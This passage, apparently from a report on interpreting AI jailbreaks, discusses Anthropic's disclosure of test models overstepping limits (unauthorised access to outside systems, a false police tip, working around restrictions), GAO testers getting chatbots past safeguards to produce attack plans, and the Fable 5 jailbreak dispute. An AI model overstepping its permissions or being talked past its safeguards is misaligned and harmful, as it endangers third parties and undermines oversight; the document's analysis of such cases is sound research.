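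Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the harm that happened, while the police were also thinking about what might have happened and how long nobody knew about the tip. The spam filter gives the police some reason to trust their own website, but no reason to trust Anthropic's control of its model, because nothing the company had set up stopped the tip or caught it at the time. A more plausible tip might have got through and sent detectives after an innocent person. Nobody has shown how likely that was, and saying it "almost happened" would be too strong, because the message had no name or contact details and went straight to spam.

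The dates also show how easily a harm can go unseen. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times. (A note in Anthropic's own report gives 8 October, as Bot Mutiny points out.) Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their records. During the ten weeks before Anthropic's discovery, anyone counting AI incidents would have counted this test as harmless.

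Fortune also reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviours in its report as forms of "persistence", in which the model can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit this very well, and Anthropic said separately that the model seemed only to have been producing example content, with no goal of misleading anyone. Even if that's right, the tip would have misled a detective who read it.

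Anthropic responded more strongly than the phrase "minimal real-world impact" might suggest. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. It quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who found the disclosure encouraging but said it underlined the need for independent verification. In the terms of the near-miss research, Anthropic described the cases as disasters that did not occur, but took precautions as if they had come closer to disaster.

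The company had already learned that a search for such cases can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August, and they contained a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January.

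Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the model found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is evidence that incidents this severe were rare in Anthropic's testing, and it is far stronger than an impression that little has gone wrong. It doesn't give a useful rate, though, because many of the transcripts probably came from settings where the model had no way to reach anyone else's systems. The 43 runs at AISI are a much smaller sample, but in those the model had an internet connection and a reason to use it, and it overstepped in about one in five.

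## How news reports shape the reading

Anthropic could search its own transcripts to find out how serious its control failures were, but most people who hear about a jailbreak have only a news story, a screenshot or a friend's account. Whoever passed it on chose what to stress, and those choices partly determine how alarming the event seems.

### Signal value

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic tried to explain why public reaction to an accident often has little to do with the number of victims. A train crash can kill dozens of people without changing how people see trains, because they think they understand them. A much smaller accident at a nuclear plant can change a whole industry if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic said such an accident has high signal value. Accidents are most likely to have it when people dread the hazard or find it new or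 poorly understood. One of his examples was Three Mile Island, which made nuclear power more expensive and much harder to defend.

Most jailbreaks do no direct harm, so they matter almost entirely for what they seem to show about the future. The reassuring and warning readings are in effect two judgments of this signal value. Someone who sees a jailbreak as an ordinary software bug will treat it like the train crash, as an isolated failure, while someone who thinks nobody really understands these systems will treat it like the reactor accident, as a sign of worse to come. Signal value only describes how people react, though, and they can read too much or too little into an event.

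### How a risk grows or shrinks on its way to the public

A year later, Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, built this idea into a broader theory in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared society to an amplifier. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, officials, campaigners, journalists and friends. Each station passes on only some of the information and adds its own interpretation. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses can lead to lawsuits, boycotts or new laws, which then make news too.

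The theory also covers reports that make risks seem smaller, though its name suggests only the opposite. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths a year in the United States but worries few people. One likely reason is that reporters have no accident to cover and no company to blame. A jailbreak could likewise seem less serious if everyone who passes the story on repeats the joke but leaves out the question of who was supposed to be in control.

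Critics say the theory is hard to test because it can explain either a rise or a fall in concern after the fact. The word "amplification" also implies that there is a correct estimate of the risk and that the public's view differs from it. Epidemiologists can supply a reasonable estimate for radon, but nobody has one for AI. We therefore often cannot tell whether a story exaggerated the danger or played it down, though we can still check what it left out.

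### Chatbots that embarrassed their companies

In December 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell a new SUV for a dollar and to call the offer legally binding. Screenshots spread widely and the dealer took the chatbot down, but nobody got a car for a dollar. The next month, a British customer of the parcel company DPD, who had been unable to trace a parcel, got the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update, much as xAI later did with Grok, and switched off the AI part of the service.

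The dealer's chatbot was jailbroken only in a loose sense, since probably nobody had thought to make it refuse one-dollar offers. But both cases were control failures, and both were funny because a company's own chatbot made it look foolish. They give a reader little to worry about, because the setting is ordinary, the user is likeable, and the damage seems to have been a few days' embarrassment. The chatbot also comes across as eager and rather dim, a combination people tend to see as harmless.

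The same facts can also be read as a warning. Each company had put a chatbot in front of its customers without being able to control what it would say. Little happened because the chatbots could apparently only write messages. If the dealer had connected its chatbot to a system that completed sales, the joke would have cost it much more money. A funny story about a chatbot that can only talk is therefore a poor guide to the risks of an agent that can buy, sell or run commands.

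These stories do have one merit that many alarming ones lack. The reader learns how things turned out.

### Jailbreaking as a game

Other stories are about the jailbreaker. In the Fortune article *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who ran a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. The article quotes Albert comparing getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, placed Albert in a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools. That tradition goes back at least to the "phone phreaks", who began hacking telephone systems in the 1950s.

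This kind of story presents the jailbreaker as the hero and the chatbot as a puzzle. That fits the second step of the reassuring argument, because the fun lies in getting the machine to do what a person wants. OpenAI also seems to take jailbreaking in good humor. A spokesperson said the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, though it may ban those who keep breaking its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering paying people to find weak spots.

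Metz's article mentions that jailbreaks had yielded instructions for making weapons, and Brockman expected the stakes to rise a lot over time. But it describes no case in which someone used a jailbroken answer to hurt anybody, and readers learn what might go wrong from people who were mostly having fun.

Burrell told Metz that jailbreaks can give people a sense of control over a new technology, but that they are also a kind of warning, because they show early on how people will use AI in ways nobody intended. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had gotten results that fit both readings. He coaxed a resistant ChatGPT into predicting the winner of a basketball tournament, and the prediction was wrong. He also got Bing's chatbot to list an evil AI from a thought experiment among Riedl's friends, and concluded that he could probably cause chaos if he wanted to. The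 wrong prediction makes ChatGPT seem like a toy, while the Bing result, though just as silly, shows that an outsider could influence what the chatbot told people.

### An official test and ten headlines

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released a much grimmer report on 18 November 2026. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* describes how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a viable attack plan in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past all of them.

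Ten headlines show how differently journalists can describe the same test. They fall into three groups according to who does the planning:

- Investigators get the chatbots to do it in an Associated Press story, Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), and in Charles's *Government Investigators Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Generate Detailed Terrorist Attack Plans* (2026).
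- Somebody uses or tricks the chatbots, but the headline doesn't name them, in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).
- The AI does the planning in Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026), FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), 710 WOR's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026), Gliha and Freeman's *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026), CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (2026).

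Ten headlines are too few to show how the press as a whole covered the report, but they do show that a reader's first impression could concern capability, disposition or control. Gliha and Freeman's headline is about capability, or what AI can do. The word "caught" in Lichtenberg's headline suggests disposition, as though the government had discovered chatbots plotting by themselves. The article's first sentence corrects this by explaining that investigators posed as would-be attackers. ABC News and Raw Story mentioned the safeguards, which points towards control.

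The clearest comparison is between two headlines on nearly the same story. In the Associated Press headline, a watchdog gets platforms to plan attacks. CBS News ran a version of the story under a headline in which platforms plan an attack "when asked to", which omits that the chatbots at first refused. GAO's own wording also varied. In its report's title, the testing used the platforms to create the plans, while the title of an accompanying GAO video is a question about whether the platforms "would create" them.

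Research on blame suggests why this might matter. A headline about investigators presents the result as someone's deliberate act, and some readers may decide that the investigators are the whole explanation. A headline about chatbots alone suggests that they have plans of their own, which the test gave no evidence of. A sceptic who then learns that investigators were involved may dismiss the entire story. Neither version mentions anyone who had a duty to prevent the result. None of the ten headlines makes the developers the actor, although Kevin Walsh of GAO, who presented the findings, drew his main conclusion about them. FedScoop reported him saying that the tests were evidence that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, which is close to the warning reading.

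Walsh's account also fits the comparison of a chatbot to a guard who believes every story. He said the chatbots are built to assist, and "that assistance will help good guys, and it'll help bad guys". He thought the technology could not yet work out the motive behind a question.

All of this assumes that headlines affect how people read a jailbreak. That seems likely, because many people read only the headline, but no one has tested the effect of these ten headlines in an experiment. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing people the Associated Press text under each of its two headlines.

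### What the coverage said about harm

The investigators did not carry out any of the plans, so the test hurt nobody. This is obvious on reflection, but Mascaro's story does not state it. FedScoop comes closer by quoting GAO's hypothetical conclusion that the investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and acted on the plans.

Besides the test, ABC News covered real cases, reporting that gunmen had used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to the authorities. Anthropic had also disclosed in September that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. These cases matter for the fourth step of the reassuring argument because a record of harmless screenshots leaves out people who keep quiet about what they are doing. But ABC News didn't report whether the gunmen had to jailbreak anything, or whether they would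 have managed just as well without AI.

The second question is about marginal risk, meaning how much danger the chatbots added, and GAO addressed it only in part. GAO acknowledged that the information in the plans was not new, but said the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. According to Raw Story, the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether people could have found the same material with a search engine. That is a fair objection to claims about marginal risk, but it doesn't affect the claim about control, because the companies meant their chatbots to refuse and a search engine's results can't show whether they did.

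Lichtenberg's report had the most dramatic headline but also an unusually careful list of the test's limits. GAO tried each chatbot on one scenario, and Walsh said this was not a statistically significant sample. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person would probably be able to carry it out, but it did not test every step, and some details were wrong. OpenAI and Google pointed out that the chatbots had been running on older models. One attempt per chatbot can't show how often such attempts succeed or which company's safeguards are best, but a single success does show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail.

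The safeguards didn't fail every time. One company told GAO that it had refused about a third of the prompts and steered another third towards something less harmful, FedScoop reported. Walsh remarked that this was almost showing off the safeguards. Raw Story reported that one company locked GAO's account, but only after the chatbot had provided the information. According to Mascaro, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it could not verify GAO's findings.

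The same article on outages shows how a story can gain signal value from other news reported alongside it. Lichtenberg's full headline also mentions faulty software patches that had disrupted banks and airlines that week. The text makes clear that nobody had blamed a terrorist for the outages and that GAO's report does not deal with patching. Someone who read only the headline could easily think the outages and the report were part of one AI crisis.

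The message also became stronger as it passed from GAO to Congress. GAO called misuse of the technology a growing risk to national and economic security, and made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that someone will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack if Congress does not act. Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised a hearing on AI safety, which will produce more coverage. Kasperson and colleagues described this kind of chain. The test didn't measure how likely such an attack is, so it can't show whether the stronger message is an exaggeration.

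### Whether coverage changes minds

People's reactions to AI news depend partly on which stories the press covers. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles on AI published by news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in the articles. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common overall. In the United States, these were also the most prominent in left-leaning outlets, while malicious use was the most prominent in right-leaning ones.

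So a reader's choice of outlet may affect which dangers come to mind when a jailbreak makes the news. But the sample leaves out paywalled articles, and Allaham and colleagues sorted harms by subject, so their results don't show how many jailbreak stories are comic, admiring or alarmed. The study also doesn't show how the articles affected readers.

In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) asked 1,000 American adults in August 2023 whether they worried that AI would spread misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. They found that 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned. People who came across news about AI more often were more likely to be concerned, but whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT made no significant difference.

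Of seven sources of AI news, only television was linked to significantly more concern. The odds of being concerned were 1.47 times as high for people who got AI news from television as for people who didn't. If 80% of non-viewers were concerned, for example, about 85% of viewers would be. The estimate for print was almost as large but less certain, so television may not be the only source linked to more concern. The link with television was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

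These are all correlations. Television may make people worry about AI, or worried people may watch more news about it. A third factor, such as an interest in politics, could also lead to both. According to one heading in the article, AI news contributes to rising concern. A single survey can't establish that, although the researchers acknowledge the problem elsewhere. They also didn't measure what the television news contained. And someone can worry about fake election videos but still think a jailbroken chatbot is harmless.

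*Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) applied the social amplification theory to AI errors in a survey of 811 people in mainland China who used generative AI. Those who perceived more hallucinations also tended to see more risk, and the link ran through a belief that the media were hyping the problem. People who held that belief, like those who felt more at risk, were more inclined to share information about AI's errors, but apparently no more careful to verify what they read.

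These results are correlations too, and "media hype" here means how people perceived the coverage, not what journalists published. People already nervous about AI may remember the alarming stories best. Also, unlike jailbreaks, hallucinations happen to users who did nothing to cause them, which probably makes them harder to dismiss.

Evidence of cause and effect has to come from topics other than AI. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, passed messages along 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four balanced articles on the dangers and benefits of a topic, then wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one for the person after that. Half the chains dealt with nuclear power, which people dread, and half with food additives, which they dread less.

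The messages became more negative as they passed along the chain. Over the whole chain, 74% of the statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The rise from link to link was significant only for nuclear power, but the difference between the two rises was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that dread makes messages become negative faster. After taking part, participants rated the risk of their topic an average of 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, with about the same increase for both topics.

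If stories about jailbreaks change the same way, a report about attack plans would probably become more alarming as people retold it. A story about a one-dollar car seems less likely to, because it contains little to dread. It might even become funnier and lose what it implied about control, but Jagiello and Hills did not study jokes. Their participants also passed messages to strangers in a study, while people who share a screenshot can usually share the article too.

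The experiment also tested whether the original facts could make the messages more accurate and less negative. At the sixth link, each chain split in two. In one branch, the next person read only the latest message, and in the other they also read the four balanced articles. People who read the articles distorted 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% in the other branch, but their messages weren't clearly less negative. In the nuclear chains, people who had read both the articles and the latest message wrote more negatively than the first person, who had read only the articles. With just seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in negativity. People who already knew more about the topic passed on fewer negative statements and changed their minds less.

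## How one jailbreak was read in the Claude Fable 5 shutdown

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users in response to a jailbreak. Officials, Anthropic, security experts and bloggers then argued in public about what jailbreaks of the model showed. Most of the argument was about one Amazon research report, which few of them had read.

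### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners to help them defend software against hackers, while the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep its users from accessing those abilities.

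Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

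Accounts of the next few hours differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic.

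The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison, who was running a script that tried Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

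On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

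The government gave less detail about why it had lifted the order. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and "ensure alignment across the US Government", which seems to mean agreement among its agencies. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic said in their posts that officials had come to see the original jailbreak as harmless. Officials had asked for a fix and got one, so the model's return doesn't show who was right.

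### How officials and Anthropic read it

The main readings of the Fable 5 jailbreaks were as follows.

| Who | What they concluded | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | Outsiders could reach dangerous hacking abilities | A fix, or no public release |
| Anthropic | The safeguards had a narrow gap, which gave no special advantage | To keep the model available |
| Security experts who opposed the order | The model had done routine defensive work | An end to the order |
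| Critics of Anthropic's safety claims | The safeguards had failed within days | Less confidence in such claims |
| Critics of strict safeguards | The filters were blocking useful work | Looser restrictions |

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

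Officials took the jailbreak as a warning about weak control over an unusually capable model, not about jailbreaks in general. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials were also judging the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

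The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak, and nobody has made public what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order.

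Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. It had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which left a margin of safety before the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's researchers had got past the filters but were still well within that margin. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks like this from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, though the company thought it likely that somebody eventually would.

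Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and its first description was incomplete. Its 12 June statement mentioned only that the technique had found a few known, minor weaknesses. Its 30 June post added the code for exploiting one of them and evidence that other models could write the same code.

Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, and it did not argue that jailbreaks are nothing to worry about. Its position was close to the view that easy jailbreaks are a warning about weak control. But it opposed recalling models over narrow jailbreaks, arguing that this would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is a good reason not to adopt such a standard, although someone already worried about AI could also take it as an alarming description of the industry.

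### Why security experts were unimpressed

Before the order, Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security company Luta Security. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 had helped with work defenders do every day, and that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. She denied that this was a bypass. It was still a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, because the model did something Anthropic had set its filters to block, but a jailbreak can break a developer's rule without producing anything dangerous.

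Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses but "not uniquely good" at it.

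The large number of signatures is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it seems, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The signatories knew more about what other models could do than about the jailbreak, since many of them used such models at work.

The security experts who wanted Fable 5 back didn't think AI was harmless. They wrote in their letter that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". They wanted the model back because they took the threat from hackers seriously and thought defenders needed the best tools. One security executive, quoted in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, said defenders must assume that their adversaries already have models this powerful, or nearly so, and are using them as weapons.

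Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. The first prediction looks wrong if the new filter works as well as Anthropic says, but the second looks right, since Anthropic admits that the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Other users complained too, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some found basic biology questions blocked after the model came back. These critics think developers have drawn the line in the wrong place, which is different from thinking that AI needs no safeguards.

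Others were more troubled that people kept getting past the safeguards. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called Fable 5 "the supposed safe version" of a model that could help with cyberattacks, and noted how quickly someone had bypassed the restriction. This jailbreak was separate from Amazon's and came from a person who has jailbroken many other models. One reader commented that it was hubris to call a system safe because its makers had tested it heavily. Anthropic considered the failures less serious, and classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

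Another of Schneier's readers thought the jailbreak meant "not much", because the vast majority of users lack the skill and tools to do the same. People who are reassured by a jailbreak usually give almost the opposite reason, that it was easy. The experts who defended Fable 5, for example, were calm partly because Amazon's request was ordinary. People can find a jailbreak reassuring whether it was easy or hard, which suggests that its difficulty is sometimes not what convinces them.

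### If other models can do it too

The best argument for not worrying about Amazon's jailbreak is about marginal risk, the risk a system adds to existing dangers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have done much to develop this idea. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they and their co-authors applied it to models that anyone can download. They recommended first establishing how serious a threat already is and how well existing defences work, and only then asking what the model adds. They found that most research at the time had too little evidence to show what the models added.

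Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether an output is dangerous depends on information the model doesn't have. The same request for a persuasive email could come from someone selling shoes or someone committing fraud. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters, should lie outside the model. Amazon's jailbreak fits their argument well, because a list of a program's weaknesses is useful both for repairing it and for breaking into it.

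Applied to Fable 5, the marginal-risk argument has four premises:

1. A jailbreak adds danger only if it lets people do harm that they otherwise couldn't do, or couldn't do as easily.
2. Other available models give the same help.
3. People who want to misuse that help can get it from those models at least as easily.
4. The jailbreak does not give access to anything more dangerous.

So this jailbreak adds no danger.

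The first premise mostly defines what it means to add danger, and it seems reasonable. If a house has two open doors, locking one of them won't do much to keep burglars out.

For the second, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same weaknesses. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those weaknesses, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which later sent the false tip to Philadelphia police.

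These results come from Anthropic, but they agree with what the outside experts had said. They don't rule out that Fable 5 is better at hacking than the other models. According to Moussouris, the researchers used software with weaknesses that were already known or that they had planted themselves. All eight models may have passed because the task was easy, and an easy task wouldn't reveal differences in their skill.

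The third premise is also fairly well supported. Anthropic said that other public models could find the weaknesses without any bypass, so jailbreaking Fable 5 would be a harder way to find them. An American export order can't stop people abroad from using a Chinese model.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about it most. Amazon's report shows what its researchers obtained, but not the most that someone could obtain with the same technique or a better one. Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and didn't find a universal jailbreak. That is substantial evidence, though a hostile government could spend far longer trying.

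Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that the jailbreak did not make anyone more dangerous. The jailbreak could still be evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand a serious attack, just as a harmless accident can have high signal value. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Anthropic was right about the fence and the cliff. If the company expected people to get over the outer fence now and then, one such case is little evidence about the barriers closer to the edge.

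### Three replies to the marginal-risk argument

Many small increases in what attackers can do can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes attackers 5% more effective than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but after 20 releases attackers are about 2.7 times as effective. The result also depends on which models are used for comparison, and five of the eight that reproduced the exploit code were Anthropic's own. This argument doesn't apply to Amazon's jailbreak if the jailbreak added nothing at all, but it is a good reason to compare new models with what people could do some years ago, as well as with last month's models.

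How easily people can get dangerous help also matters, and so does how quickly, as GAO noted about its attack plans. The marginal-risk argument can account for this if "the same help" means help that is just as quick and easy to get, but people who use the argument often compare only what the models can produce.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's jailbreak should score low on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. It should score higher on how easily people can find it, because they could stumble on something so close to an ordinary request, and press reports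 soon described it. The experts were reassured that the request was so ordinary, but this would raise the jailbreak's score for being easy to find.

The most important reply is that the danger may be widespread if many models can help hackers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, says these attacks will become far more common and sophisticated as models around the world improve. It lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

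Two months earlier, Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by pointing out that other models could do the same things. The two positions are consistent. When many models can help an attacker, withdrawing one makes little difference, but the total danger is greater than if only one could help. The fact that other models can do the same things is therefore a good reason not to single out Fable 5, but it does little to show that AI is harmless.

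### Reactions beyond the specialists

Many politicians outside the United States took the shutdown as a warning about depending on American technology. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Neither focused on how easy the jailbreak was or how dangerous the model was.

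A poll taken during the shutdown suggests that most Americans had not followed it closely. Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% had heard of Claude. Republicans favoured the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), but Democrats also trusted the government more.

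The same people were not generally relaxed about AI. Only 10% were not at all concerned about its use in large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and 15% were not at all concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down. And 81% wanted the government to be able to block an AI system's release if it found that the system posed a risk.

Verasight didn't ask what people thought the jailbreak showed, so those who trusted the government more than Anthropic may have found the jailbreak alarming or may simply distrust AI companies. Americans also don't always side with the government against Anthropic. In February, during the dispute over military uses, 47% said penalising the company was government overreach and 29% said it was necessary for national security, according to a poll reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*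 (2026). The two polls' questions are too different to show that opinion changed between February and June.

The Fable 5 case therefore shows how officials and experts read a jailbreak, but not how the public did. The closest evidence of public reaction is a handful of online comments, mostly from readers of technology and security sites. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article wanted to give the jailbreakers a medal and thought people should twist all AI models "to suit whatever our purposes are". This reader evidently saw AI as a tool that should obey its user, an idea similar to the second step of the reassuring argument, but didn't say it was harmless. Another reader thought every chatbot had the same weakness and was angry with the government for acting against only one.

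## How to report a jailbreak so that people learn from it

A short public notice with the right facts would have helped the many people who argued over the Fable 5 jailbreak without having read Amazon's report. Sandman warns that near misses often backfire as warnings, and advises anyone who uses them this way to first establish that such events lead to accidents at a known rate, if that is true. They should then stress how close this one came to an accident and how lucky everyone was, and play down how well the defences coped.

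### Why nobody can quote a rate

Someone reporting a jailbreak has no statistics to quote with it, because nobody has a count of jailbreaks or of the harms that followed. A road safety campaigner, by contrast, can quote crash figures before describing a driver who looked at a phone and swerved just in time.

Developers have part of the first count, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why the public doesn't see it. Both authors work on AI safety, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants need permission to publish their findings, and Anthropic requires it even after a fix. Several other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence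 that a jailbreak had produced clear guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply.

Information about harms is even patchier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots to get help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such cases show that some jailbreakers mean serious harm, but not how many do or how much the chatbots helped them.

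Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how severe they are and how long developers take to fix them. That would supply much of the first count but not the second, and any ratio would need updating as models improved. For now, testers can at least report what share of attempts succeeded. This shows how often a safeguard fails, which readers shouldn't mistake for how often harm occurs.

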